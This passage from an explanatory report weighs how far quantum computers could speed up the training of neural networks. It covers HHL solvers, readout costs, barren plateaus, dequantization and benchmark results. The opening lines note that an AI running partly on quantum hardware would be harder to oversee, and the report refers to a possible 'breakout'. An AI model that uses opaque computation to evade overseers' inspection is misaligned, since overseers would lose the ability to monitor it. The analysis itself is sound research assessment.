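An AI that ran partly on a quantum computer would also be harder to oversee, because nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it is running. Overseers would see what went into the quantum part and what came out, but not what happened in between. This would matter much less if the quantum computer only trained the network, because the finished weights would be ordinary numbers on ordinary chips.

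### Solving linear equations

The main hope for an exponential speedup in training is HHL, an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the unknown list.

HHL stores b in the amplitudes of a quantum state, so a list of N numbers needs only log₂N qubits. A symmetric matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions, its eigenvectors, by factors called eigenvalues. Any b is a sum of pieces along these directions, and solving the equations means dividing each piece by its eigenvalue. The quantum computer writes the eigenvalue of each piece into a second group of qubits, then rotates a helper qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to one over the eigenvalue. After erasing the second group, it measures the helper. If the result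 is 1, the remaining qubits hold the solution, and if it is 0, the computer starts again.

For example, let A have the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and let b be (1, 0). A leaves the direction (1, 1) unchanged and halves (1, −1). Since b is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), solving Ax = b doubles the second piece and gives (1.5, −0.5). HHL succeeds in five out of eight tries here, and it leaves a single qubit in the state (3|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√10. Measuring that qubit gives 0 in 90% of cases and 1 in 10%, which doesn't reveal the numbers 1.5 and −0.5, or the minus sign.

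HHL's running time grows with log N, while that of ordinary methods grows with N. HHL also takes longer when the matrix has more nonzero entries in each row (s), when the allowed error ε is smaller, or when the condition number κ is larger. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and it is 2 in the example. If s or κ grows in proportion to N, the exponential speedup is gone.

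Tu, Dubynskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms*, estimated when HHL would become faster than the conjugate gradient method, the standard method on ordinary computers. They put the crossover at a matrix with between about nine billion and 280 trillion rows, which would take HHL about ten days and on the order of 100,000 physical qubits. Their estimate excludes the resources needed to load the matrix and read out the solution.

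Tu and colleagues also make generous assumptions about hardware. They count T gates, which rotate a qubit by an eighth of a turn and, like Toffoli gates, need distilled states. In *Quantum Error Correction and Detection for Quantum Machine Learning*, Adermann, Kang and colleagues (2026) estimated that a small circuit of 10 logical qubits and 100 layers would need about 1.76 million physical qubits, nearly all of them to make the states for T gates. They assumed one error per 1,000 physical operations, and a logical cycle in their estimate takes more than 6 microseconds. Tu and colleagues assume one error per 100,000 operations and a cycle of 10 nanoseconds.

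### Turning training into linear equations

Gradient descent isn't a system of linear equations, because the slope of the loss depends nonlinearly on the weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) get around this in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* by approximating each training step with a polynomial in the weights. They then apply Carleman linearization, which treats every product of weights as a new variable.

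Suppose a network has a single weight u, and each training step replaces u with 0.9u + 0.1u². Let y₁ stand for u and y₂ for u². The step becomes y₁ → 0.9y₁ + 0.1y₂, which is linear. Squaring the update gives y₂ → 0.81y₂ plus terms in u³ and u⁴, and dropping those terms makes the update for y₂ linear too. Starting from u = 0.5, two exact steps give 0.4501 and two linearized steps give 0.4478, an error of about half a percent.

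The drawback is the huge number of variables. If products of up to three weights are included, a network with d weights needs d + d² + d³ variables, or about 10¹⁸ for a million weights. Liu and colleagues then write all the training steps as one system of equations, in which each block of rows relates one step to the one before. For 100 steps and a million weights, the system has about 10²⁰ unknowns. No ordinary computer could store them, but a quantum computer can hold them in the amplitudes of 67 qubits. An HHL-type solver then handles the entire training run at once. Its running time grows with the number of steps but only with a power of the logarithm of the network's size.

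The proof requires a small learning rate, a sparse network (most weights are zero) and "dissipative" training, in which errors shrink from step to step. The last condition roughly requires the loss to curve upward in every direction around the current weights, like the inside of a bowl. Liu and colleagues also prove a weaker result for almost dissipative training, with the time growing as the square of the number of steps.

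They tested the dissipation condition on ordinary computers, using image-recognition networks. They trained a network of 7 million weights conventionally, kept the largest 10% of the weights, and measured the curvature of the loss as training continued. Their estimate of the linearization error first fell, then grew exponentially as the directions in which the loss curves downward came to dominate. They therefore proposed reading out the weights every 100 steps and loading them again, which resets the error but loses some accuracy. For a network of 103 million weights, they measured only the starting curvature, which looked similar.

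These tests support the condition for short stretches of training, but the error estimate ignores directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and Liu and colleagues note that these are extremely abundant. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that full dissipation allows no flat directions, and calls this an unnatural requirement for typical neural networks.

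The scheme also leaves much of the work to ordinary computers. It starts from a network that has already been trained conventionally, so the quantum computer could speed up only what comes afterwards. In one variant, 10 conventional steps follow every 100 quantum ones to restore accuracy. Even an infinitely fast quantum computer would then make that stage at most 11 times faster, which is about one year of progress on a trend of 10x a year.

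*Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to inputs altered to fool them. The speedup needs much the same conditions. The paper checks the equations by simulating the quantum solver for a network with 60 weights.

### Loading data and reading out weights

The exponential speedup assumes that the data is already in the quantum computer. But loading a list of N arbitrary numbers takes at least about N operations, as many as an ordinary computer needs to do a useful computation on them. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future quantum computer could load one gigabit a second, 10,000 times less than an ordinary chip. At that rate, loading a trillion 16-bit weights would take about four and a half hours, compared with under two seconds for the chip.

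Many quantum algorithms assume a memory called QRAM, which would look up many stored entries in superposition. Nobody has built one at scale, and Hoefler and colleagues argue that its speed would face the same limit because it would also need error correction. Quantum oracle sketching, a newer technique, is meant to avoid such a memory by building the quantum input from samples of data.

Liu and colleagues avoid QRAM by requiring sparsity. The circuit needed to load a list with only r nonzero entries grows in length with r, and only slightly with the list's total size. *A comprehensive review of Quantum Machine Learning* (2024) likewise suggests pruning, the removal of weights close to zero, to ease loading. The matrix is harder to handle because the quantum computer must be able to compute any entry on demand from a compact rule. The entries describe how the loss responds to each weight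 and depend on the training data, and Wolf and colleagues know of no such rule for a general neural network. Pruning makes more of the matrix's entries zero but doesn't provide that rule.

Reading out the result is an even bigger obstacle. HHL stores the trained weights as the amplitudes of a quantum state, and each measurement returns the position of one weight and destroys the state. Sevilla and Moreno noted that the number of runs needed to recover all the weights grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. A trillion weights would take at least a trillion runs of the solver, so the exponential speedup is lost.

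Liu and colleagues therefore read out only the r nonzero weights. They first measure the state repeatedly until every nonzero weight has turned up, which takes about r ln r runs. They then use a more elaborate measurement to estimate the values to within an error ε, which takes about r³/ε² runs. For 100 nonzero weights and an error of 1%, the first stage needs about 460 runs and the second needs ten billion. If the quantum computer also had to load a trillion weights before each run, loading alone would take about five million years.

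### The cost of a full training run

Wolf and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, added up these computing requirements in November 2026. They used Liu and colleagues' scheme for an image-recognition network, with batches of 2,048 images and a window of 100 training steps. In their main case, r stays at 100 regardless of the network's size. They assumed that the quantum computer performs a T gate in 10 nanoseconds, as Tu and colleagues did, and that the ordinary computer performs a billion operations a second. They compared the two computers at three levels.

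In a comparison of the solvers alone, the quantum computer becomes faster once the network has about 1,000 weights, when a run takes on the order of 10⁹ seconds, or decades. But in this comparison the ordinary computer also solves the inflated system with d³ unknowns, which it would never need to do to train a network.

Adding readout multiplies the quantum work by ten billion and moves the crossover to about a million weights and 10¹⁹ seconds, which is longer than the age of the universe (about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds). With 10,000 nonzero weights instead of 100, the crossover moves to about 100 million weights and 10²⁹ seconds.

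A full comparison with ordinary training includes the time needed to calculate the gradient that goes into the quantum computer's equations. With that time included, the quantum computer overtakes ordinary training at about 10²¹ weights, when both methods take more than 10²⁰ seconds. The largest networks today have about 10¹² weights.

It is possible to rebuild the total from the formulas that Wolf and colleagues took from Tu and colleagues. The solver breaks its work into simulation steps, and their number is

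steps per run = √(320/3) · π · κ² · s / ε²

For a window of 100 training steps, κ is at most 202 and s is about 3r², or 30,000. With ε = 0.01, the quantum algorithm needs 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. Each of these takes 18 log₂N + 645 T gates, where N is the number of unknowns. At the crossover N is about 10⁶⁵, so each step takes about 4,500 T gates and each run about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Ten billion runs need about 1.8 × 10²⁸ T gates, which would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ seconds, or nearly six trillion years.

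By comparison, *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), a research plan for machines whose qubits are single atoms, states that quantum computers should become broadly useful at 10⁹ to 10¹² operations. Present machines are still far below that range.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of 100 nonzero weights. The number of steps grows as r² and the number of runs as r³, so the total grows as r⁵. For the quantum method to keep its better scaling, r must grow more slowly than the fifth root of the network's size, which is only about 250 for a trillion weights. Liu and colleagues kept 10% of the weights in their tests. For that fraction, Wolf and colleagues found no crossover at any size once they included readout. For the network of 7 million weights with 10% kept, the formulas give about 10⁴⁷ T gates.

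Past the crossover, training would get at most 100 times faster even if the quantum part took no time, because the quantum method still needs one ordinary gradient calculation per window, while ordinary training needs 100. A 100-fold gain equals two years of progress on a trend of 10x a year. Wolf and colleagues see an opportunity in the range of sizes where the gain is largest, but that range begins at 10²¹ weights.

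### Faster ordinary machines and better solvers

Some of the assumptions count against the quantum computer, but the ordinary machine's assumed speed of a billion operations a second favours it. One current AI chip is about a million times faster, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their times describe a single processor, not a modern cluster. Ordinary training parallelizes well, so the crossover, the network size above which the quantum computer is faster, rises nearly in proportion to the ordinary machine's total speed. Against a data center with 100,000 chips, doing 10²⁰ operations a second in all, the crossover moves from 10²¹ weights to about 10³². On those assumptions the data center would finish the 100 training steps for a trillion-weight network in about two seconds, and it would update every weight instead of 100 of them.

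However, HHL is no longer the best solver. Wolf and colleagues used a version of it because they knew of no full resource estimate, including error correction, for newer solvers. The number of steps in their version grows with κ²/ε², while in the best solvers it grows only with κ log(1/ε). *A shortcut to an optimal quantum linear system solver* (2024) proves that one of the newer solvers needs at most about 56κ + 1.05κ ln(1/ε) uses of the matrix, or about 12,300 when κ = 202 and ε = 0.01. Multiplying by s, because a matrix with more nonzero entries takes more work to apply, gives 3.7 × 10⁸ steps, about a million times fewer than before.

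Measured requirements are lower still. *Constant Factor Analysis of Optimal Quantum Linear Solvers in Practice* (Costa, Dalzell and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations on random matrices with 32 and 64 rows. In one typical case the method needed about 30κ uses of the matrix, compared with a proven limit of 48κ, and a rival method was up to 2.3 times more efficient. Savings of this size make little difference to a total of 10²⁸.

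The crossovers below are based on the rough assumption that each step of the better solver uses as many T gates as a step of HHL. The T-gate counts and running times are for the crossover against the slower machine.

| Quantum method | T gates | Quantum running time | Crossover size against 10⁹ operations per second | Against 10²⁰ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHL with readout | 2 × 10²⁸ | 6 trillion years | 10²¹ weights | 10³² weights |
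| Better solver with readout | 10²² | 4 million years | 7 × 10¹⁴ weights | 10²⁶ weights |
| Better solver, readout free | 6 × 10¹¹ | under 2 hours | 3 × 10⁴ weights | 7 × 10¹⁵ weights |

The better solver reduces the T-gate count by a factor of about a million, but readout still requires ten billion repetitions. Without those repetitions, the count would fall within the range where quantum computers are supposed to become useful, so readout is the step most worth improving. Wolf and colleagues suggest more efficient measurement schemes, or a training method that uses partial results without needing the full list of weights. Even then, a quantum computer would match the speed of a modern data center only on networks several thousand times larger than any today.

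Several of the remaining simplifications favour the quantum computer. If a T gate took 10 microseconds, as Hoefler and colleagues assume for their optimistic future machine, every quantum running time in the table would be a thousand times longer. The solver's output also contains all the training steps, but only the last is useful. If the amplitudes were spread evenly over the steps, about 99 runs in 100 would return a result from the wrong step, and Wolf and colleagues do not count those runs.

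The repetitions are independent, so they could run in parallel. Ten billion quantum computers would cut the better solver's four million years to a few hours. If the estimate by Tu and colleagues applies here, each machine would need on the order of 100,000 physical qubits.

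## Quantum neural networks on ordinary data

The methods in the last section use a quantum computer to train an ordinary neural network, and they need machines far larger than any that exist. A quantum neural network is instead a quantum circuit with adjustable settings, and researchers can already run small ones on today's error-prone hardware. To contribute to a breakout, such circuits would have to learn from text, images and code better than ordinary networks do.

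### From data to prediction

Training repeats four steps. A program encodes an example by rotating qubits through angles that depend on the data. It applies more gates, whose angles are the network's adjustable settings, and then measures one or more qubits. An ordinary computer compares the result with the correct answer and changes the settings.

The smallest case has one qubit, which starts in state 0, and one example, x = 1, whose correct answer is +1. The circuit rotates the qubit by x and then by an adjustable angle θ. If a measured 0 counts as +1 and a measured 1 as −1, the average over many runs is cos(x + θ). With θ = 0.5 the average is 0.07. To find how the average changes with θ, the program runs the circuit with θ a quarter turn higher and then a quarter turn lower. Half the difference between the two averages is exactly the slope, here about −1. One step of gradient descent on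 the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, then moves θ to 0.31 and the output to 0.25.

Larger circuits use many qubits and add gates that entangle them, so the qubits no longer have separate states. Many designs also repeat the encoding between the adjustable layers.

Even this basic procedure takes a huge number of circuit runs. Backpropagation finds all the slopes of an ordinary network in one backward pass because it can store every intermediate value. A quantum circuit can't do this, since measuring an intermediate state destroys it, so the program has to run the circuit at two shifted values of every angle. A circuit with a million angles, a tiny number compared with the weights in present AI models, would need two billion runs to learn from one example if each value took 1,000 measurements. At a million runs a second, that would take about half an hour.

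Running an ordinary neural network on a quantum computer doesn't make it a quantum neural network. Quantum gates can also do ordinary arithmetic on definite 0s and 1s, and the machine then works as a slow ordinary computer. *Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware* (2025) describes a network that is ordinary, with two-valued units, when one parameter is zero. Raising the parameter adds quantum effects. The paper examines images that the ordinary version gets wrong and the quantum version gets right. These images show that the two versions behave differently, but not that the quantum version is more accurate overall, because there may be just as many images that only the ordinary version gets right.

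### Barren plateaus

As quantum neural networks grow, the signal that guides their training fades. McClean, Boixo and colleagues (2018), in *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes*, studied circuits with random settings, the usual starting point for training. They proved that for a wide class of these circuits the average slope is zero, and that its variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, n:

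variance of the slope ≈ 1 / 2ⁿ

A typical slope is therefore about 1/2^(n/2). Their simulations of 2 to 24 qubits showed the same exponential decline. They called such a landscape a barren plateau because almost any change to the settings barely affects the loss.

This is a practical problem because measuring the slope takes so many runs. An average over N runs has a random error of about 1/√N, so with n qubits the slope stands out from the noise only after about 2ⁿ runs. For 20 qubits that is a million runs, which take one second at a million runs a second. For 50 qubits the typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and measuring a single slope takes about 2⁵⁰ (10¹⁵) runs, or 36 years at the same speed. With fewer runs, the program follows random errors. A good result on ten qubits is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on fifty.

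*A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the size of the space in which quantum circuits operate. The loss measures how closely two vectors line up, and the number of dimensions grows exponentially with the number of qubits. With so many dimensions, two vectors chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular. Algorithms such as Shor's avoid the problem in the same space because each of their gates has a specific purpose, while a circuit that starts from random settings has no such design. There are steep regions around good solutions, but they make up an exponentially small share of the loss landscape.

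Hardware errors can also flatten the loss landscape. In a simple model, each layer of gates has a probability p of scrambling the state completely, so L layers shrink the signal by a factor of (1 − p)ᴸ. With p = 1% and 1,000 layers, the signal falls to about 1/23,000 of its size, and the circuit needs about 500 million times as many measurements. Larocca and colleagues add that switching training methods doesn't remove a plateau, because every method has to detect differences in the loss that are too small to measure.

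Barren plateaus may not be permanent, because deep ordinary networks also once had vanishing slopes and researchers found ways around them. But a very small slope is harder to calculate on a quantum computer, where each extra decimal digit normally takes 100 times as many runs, than on an ordinary computer, where it takes only a little more arithmetic.

### Circuits that avoid the plateaus

Some circuits provably have no barren plateaus, for instance because they use only a few layers and measure a single qubit, obey a symmetry of the problem, or start from very small angles. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) examines eleven families of such circuits and finds that, in every family, the restrictions that remove the plateaus also make the circuits easy to simulate on an ordinary computer.

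The circuits with few layers show why. Suppose a circuit applies ten layers of gates between neighbors in a row of 1,000 qubits, and then one qubit is measured. Influence spreads only a short distance with each layer, so at most 20 qubits can affect the result. An ordinary computer can ignore the other 980 and track about a million amplitudes, which is easy for a laptop. In the other families, too, the part of the computation that matters stays within a small part of the huge space. This keeps the slopes large, but it also lets an ordinary computer simulate the circuit.

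Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Researchers show some quantum learning models are classically simulable* (2026) reports that ordinary computers can simulate some quantum learning models. If the input is a quantum state from an experiment, a quantum device may have to measure it first, but the training can then run on an ordinary computer.

Cerezo and colleagues present this as a pattern across known cases, not as a theorem. They also note that a simulation can require too much computing to be practical even if the amount grows only polynomially with the circuit's size, so polynomial quantum speedups remain possible. For some families of circuits, the simulation is reliable at most randomly chosen settings, but not at all of them. Training moves a circuit towards settings that are far from random, so it could reach settings that ordinary computers can't simulate.

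The quantum convolutional neural network belongs to this less certain group. It alternates layers of gates with steps that discard half of the qubits, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 qubits to one. In *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are Effectively Classically Simulable*, Bermejo, Braccia and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary program could replace the network throughout training. The network's output is a weighted sum of many measurements on the input qubits, and at random settings the average weight of a measurement falls exponentially with the number of qubits it involves. Their program, called a classical surrogate, therefore keeps only the measurements on small groups of qubits and adjusts its own settings to solve the task.

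The largest test used simulated states of a chain of 1,024 magnetic particles, and the task was to tell two phases of the chain apart. Of the roughly 10⁶¹⁶ possible measurements on 1,024 qubits, about 4.7 million involve only one or two qubits, and the surrogate needed only the 400 most informative of these. With 100 measurement records per state, it classified more than 90% of new states correctly while running on a laptop. The whole experiment used at most 20,000 measurements. Training the quantum network itself takes at least 5,000 per example at every step, or at least 100 million for 200 steps on 100 examples.

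Bermejo and colleagues also tested the surrogate on ordinary images, shrunk to fit into 8 qubits. It had to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, items of clothing, satellite views and traffic signs. With the pixel values stored as amplitudes, it scored between 91% and 100% on all eight pairs. An ordinary computer can simulate 8 qubits exactly, so the important result is that measurements on one or two qubits were enough. Classifying these datasets, which earlier papers had used as evidence for quantum convolutional networks, doesn't require the part of the computation that is hard to simulate.

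Harder data makes the surrogate less reliable. *Benchmarking Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks and their classical surrogates* (2026) repeats the comparison with 8 and 12 qubits on more complicated models of interacting particles. Some surrogates that dropped too many terms had a higher final loss than the quantum network, or their results varied much more from run to run. This could matter for materials research, but it is weak evidence that a quantum network would help with text or images, because the difficulty came from quantum states.

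### Exceptions by design

Ordinary computers provably can't match some trainable quantum networks, if standard assumptions about hard problems hold. *On the Relation Between Trainability and De-quantization of Variational Quantum Learning Models* (Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build one. One part of the circuit computes a function Q(x) that is easy for a quantum computer and hard for an ordinary one. A separate part contains all the adjustable angles, and its output is as easy to maximize as cos θ in the one-qubit example. The network multiplies the two outputs. Gradient descent quickly brings the second to 1, and the network then computes Q(x) correctly.

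So a network can be trainable without being easy to imitate, and the pattern that Cerezo and colleagues found isn't a general law. They had built a similar exception themselves. But the designers put the answer into the circuit before training began, so there was almost nothing left to learn. Gil-Fuster and colleagues concede that one could call their models contrived, and write that all natural-looking models so far are either trainable or hard to imitate, but not both.

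Another exception offers a polynomial advantage instead of an exponential one. *Arbitrary Polynomial Separations in Trainable Quantum Machine Learning* (Anschuetz and Gao, *Quantum*, January 2026) proves that certain easily trained quantum networks need much less memory than any ordinary network, including the transformers behind today's language models, on a specially designed sequence task. The saving can be any fixed power of the memory size. It is unknown whether real language has enough of that task's structure for a similar saving.

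It is probably more practical to start training near a good solution. The program might then avoid the plateau, and ordinary computers might not be able to simulate the region where it trains. Larocca and colleagues consider this one of the most promising approaches, but warn that a region with steep slopes may not lead to the best solution. Another option is to train a circuit on an ordinary computer and use the quantum computer only to draw samples from it, since sampling can be hard for an ordinary computer even when training is easy.

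### Matching a quantum algorithm without simulating it

An ordinary program can make a quantum circuit unnecessary by doing the same job about as well, without imitating the circuit. Finding such a program for a supposed quantum speedup is called dequantization, and the best-known case concerns product recommendations.

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers. It treats the customers' preferences as a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product, and assumes that the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying tastes explain most of the entries. The quantum computer loads a customer's row into amplitudes, keeps only the part that fits the main tastes, and measures it to get a product the customer will probably like. The running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size,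 and every ordinary method known at the time was exponentially slower.

In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, found an ordinary algorithm that removed the exponential gap. The quantum algorithm needs the table in a data structure that stores running totals of the squared entries, so that the machine can load a row quickly. Tang noticed that an ordinary computer can use the same totals to draw random entries with probability proportional to their squares. If a row contains 3 and 4, the squares are 9 and 16, so it draws the second entry with probability 16/25. Measuring the quantum state gives the same odds. Tang's algorithm draws a modest number of rows and columns, works out the main tastes from the small table they form, and samples a recommendation from those.

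A fair comparison gives both computers equally convenient access to the data. *Quantum Machine Learning in 2026*, an assessment by Marin Ivezic, the founder of a quantum consulting firm, reports that researchers have since repeated the result for other algorithms. Once the ordinary program gets comparable access, the exponential gap shrinks to a polynomial one.

That polynomial gap can still be large, because the running time of Tang's algorithm grows with high powers of the rank and the required precision. The method also relies on low rank, so it doesn't dequantize HHL on sparse matrices of high rank, and it doesn't apply to factoring. But low rank is common in ordinary data, where a few patterns often explain most of the variation, so dequantization removes exponential speedups in a setting where they would have been useful for machine learning.

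Dequantization can also work on quantum neural networks. In the one-qubit example, the output cos(x + θ) equals cos θ · cos x − sin θ · sin x. This is a mixture of cos x and sin x for any θ, so an ordinary program can skip the circuit and fit the two coefficients directly. Bigger circuits produce mixtures of many waves, sometimes exponentially many, and the program then tries a random selection of them. *Potential and limitations of random Fourier features for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (Sweke, Recio-Armengol and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which this succeeds at predicting numerical values. They depend on the problem, the circuit and how the program selects the waves, so the method doesn't work on every quantum network.

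Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* why matching what a quantum circuit can learn is easier than simulating the circuit. An ordinary computer may be able to calculate every function that a circuit can produce without being able to work out which gate settings produce which function. Learning doesn't require that information, because the ordinary program can search through the functions using its own settings.

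### Scores on ordinary datasets

The theory doesn't rule out that quantum neural networks work better in practice than anyone can prove, as ordinary neural networks did for decades. Experiments could show this, but their results depend heavily on how good the competing ordinary model is.

In the broadest comparison, published in 2024, Joseph Bowles and colleagues tested how well 12 popular quantum models sorted examples from 160 small datasets into two categories. According to *A Multiclass Quantum Aligned Centroid Kernel* (2026), which reuses most of the datasets, the tasks included shrunken images of handwritten digits and artificial patterns of points, and the ordinary competitor was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that off-the-shelf ordinary models generally did better. Removing the entangling gates often left the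 quantum models equally or more accurate. Without entanglement, an ordinary computer can simulate each qubit separately, so what these models learned owed little to quantum effects.

Later studies mostly agree. In December 2025, Sheoran and colleagues published a comparison on five datasets in *Scientific Reports*. By Ivezic's count, logistic regression, one of the simplest ordinary methods, did best on three of them, and another ordinary method did best on a fourth. A quantum support vector machine, which uses a quantum computer only to measure how similar two examples are, did best on the fifth. The quantum neural network scored 14 to 23% on a dataset with three kinds of wine, where random guessing would get about 33%, and below 50% on both tasks with two categories. *Performance Analysis of Quantum Support Vector Classifiers and Quantum Neural Networks* (2025) used the Iris dataset, measurements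 of 150 flowers from three species. An ordinary support vector machine did best, the quantum version was less than 0.1% behind, and the quantum neural network did worst.

Some results favor quantum models. *Multi-channel convolutional neural quantum embedding* (2025) compares them with ordinary networks on pairs of image categories. The best quantum model scored 85.8% at telling cars from airplanes, against 81.3% for the best ordinary one, and 95.3% against 91.9% on frogs and ships. But the ordinary networks replaced only the quantum part of a larger system, and had just 18 or 50 adjustable settings there, against 15 for the quantum circuit. This suggests that a quantum circuit may do more with very few settings, but not that it can compete with a normal image classifier, which has millions of weights and sorts all ten categories of the same dataset with over 99% accuracy.

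Vhaduri and colleagues also reported a small number of settings as their main result: in May 2026, they wrote that a quantum network for handwritten digits used 94% fewer than its ordinary competitor. Ivezic points out that they simulated all their quantum models on ordinary computers. At the largest size, the quantum model took about 121,000 seconds to run, while the ordinary one took 98 seconds. These times are weak evidence of how fast a real quantum computer would be, but a model that an ordinary computer can simulate in a day and a half doesn't need quantum hardware.

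The most prominent claim on real business data came in September 2025, from IBM and the bank HSBC. They passed data on bond trading through an IBM quantum processor and gave the output to ordinary prediction models, whose test scores improved by up to 34%. The improvement appeared only with the noisy processor. When the companies simulated the same circuits without errors, the models did no better than with the original data. If the benefit comes from the errors, adding suitable random noise on an ordinary computer might work just as well, and Ivezic notes that the experiment didn't rule this out.

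## Proven quantum advantages in learning

The strongest case for quantum machine learning comes from mathematical proofs, as benchmarks on ordinary datasets show little sign of a quantum gain. Theorists have proved that quantum machines can learn some things with far fewer measurements than any other method. In April 2026 a team also proved that a quantum computer can learn from ordinary data with far less memory than an ordinary computer needs.

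### Learning from quantum data

To learn about an unknown quantum state, a physicist has to prepare many copies and measure them, and each measurement destroys the copy it is made on. Some pairs of properties also cannot both be measured exactly on one copy. For a single qubit, one such pair is Z, which distinguishes |0⟩ from |1⟩, and X, which distinguishes |0⟩ + |1⟩ from |0⟩ − |1⟩.

Measuring two copies together avoids this problem. X and Z conflict because applying them in the opposite order flips the sign of the result. On a pair of copies the two sign flips cancel, so the product of the two X values doesn't conflict with the product of the two Z values, and one joint measurement gives both. The average of the X product is the square of the average X value, and the same is true for Z. Repeating the joint measurement therefore gives the size of both averages but not their signs.

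This saves little for one qubit, but n qubits have 4ⁿ such properties, and joint measurements on pairs of copies give information about all of them at once. Estimating every size takes a number of pairs that grows in proportion to n, while measuring one copy at a time takes a number of copies that grows like 2ⁿ. A review from Google, *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), notes that such exponential gaps exist even when the particles are not entangled. More computing power can't close the gap, because the measurement records don't contain the missing information.

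A similar method works with light. In *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (*Science*, 2025), Liu, Brunel and colleagues studied a process that randomly shifts the amplitude and phase of 100 successive light pulses, or modes. The uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring both shifts precisely on a single pulse, so the team made entangled pairs of pulses, sent one of each pair through the process and kept the other as a reference. In a perfectly entangled pair, the amplitudes and phases are both exactly correlated, so any deviation in a joint measurement must come from the process.

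Their entanglement was imperfect, but it cut the noise in the joint measurement to about a third. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with this noise, so the exponent also fell to about a third. An unentangled method would have needed an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. Dividing the exponent by three reduces that to its cube root, about two million, and the experiment needed roughly ten million. Liu, Brunel and colleagues calculate that, at the experiment's speed, entanglement cuts the measuring time from more than twenty million years to under 15 minutes.

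The figure of twenty million years is extrapolated from smaller tests of one particular unentangled method. To show an advantage over every unentangled method, the team played a guessing game. A dealer chose a process that either had or lacked a certain feature, and revealed where to look for it only after the measurements. Using entanglement, the team guessed right 56.3% of the time with 120 pulses and 100,000 samples, which took 12 seconds. Without entanglement, the same number of samples can beat a coin toss by at most four parts in 100 billion. Matching 56.3% would take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ samples, or more than 600 years. The team built the process for this test. In *Proven quantum advantage*, Jensen (2025) reports that Ulrik Andersen, a senior member of the team, hopes the result will help others find areas where the approach is useful.

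A quantum computer could also process quantum states before measuring them. Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, calculated when this would give an advantage despite hardware errors. In their task, each state stores a hidden yes-or-no function in the signs of its amplitudes. A hidden pattern, which the learner can work out from labeled examples, sorts the function's inputs into pairs. The learner has to name a pair and say whether the function has the same value at both inputs. A quantum learner finds the pattern first and then builds a circuit that makes the paired amplitudes interfere, so it needs only one copy of each new state. A learner that has to measure every state before it knows the pattern can't reliably choose the right circuit, because with 40 qubits there are about half a trillion possible patterns.

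Danaci and colleagues predict a clear separation at 30 to 40 noisy qubits, where the learner that measures first would need months or years of data to catch up. They extrapolated from simulations of circuits of up to 22 qubits, using models of three kinds of device. They call the task "contrived".

Today's AI trains on text, images and code, which aren't quantum states, so none of these advantages speeds up its training. Tomašev and colleagues say it is still unclear which practical problems the known exponential advantages apply to. Using them would require sensors that capture many qubits at once and better ways to move fragile states between devices. Tomašev and colleagues expect quantum computers' first real contribution to AI to be training data, a use that Spiropulu and Neven also proposed. With such data, even simple ordinary models can provably solve some quantum problems that ordinary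 computers probably can't simulate directly.

### Turning samples into small rotations

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) introduced quantum oracle sketching, a way to load ordinary data without quantum random access memory (QRAM).

Quantum algorithms access their data through an operation called an oracle, and each use of it is a query. In the simplest case, the data is a list of N yes-or-no entries, and the oracle flips the sign of amplitude x whenever entry x is yes. Building the oracle directly requires the whole list, but building an approximate version, called a sketch, requires only a stream of randomly drawn entries. Each amplitude has a size and a direction, and the direction is called its phase. For each yes drawn at position x, the computer turns the phase of amplitude x by a small angle, 180° × N/M, where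 M is the total number of samples. It makes no change for a no, and it discards each sample after processing it. Each entry is drawn about M/N times, so the turns for a yes add up to about 180°, which is a sign flip.

With four entries and 400 samples, each turn is 1.8°. A yes entry should appear 100 times, but its count is typically off by about nine, which puts the total off by about 16°. Overshooting and undershooting partly cancel when averaged over many runs, and the remaining error depends on the square of the deviation. For N entries and M samples, this error is proportional to N/M, so an oracle with error ε needs on the order of N/ε samples.

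Random rotations generally produce an error of about N²/M. Zhao and colleagues explain that an error this large would eliminate any quantum advantage. The sketch has a smaller error because each rotation affects only one amplitude, so errors in different entries don't compound.

Most algorithms query the oracle many times. If an algorithm makes Q queries and its total error has to stay below ε, each query may contribute only ε/Q, which takes about NQ/ε samples. The queries together need

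M ≈ NQ²/ε

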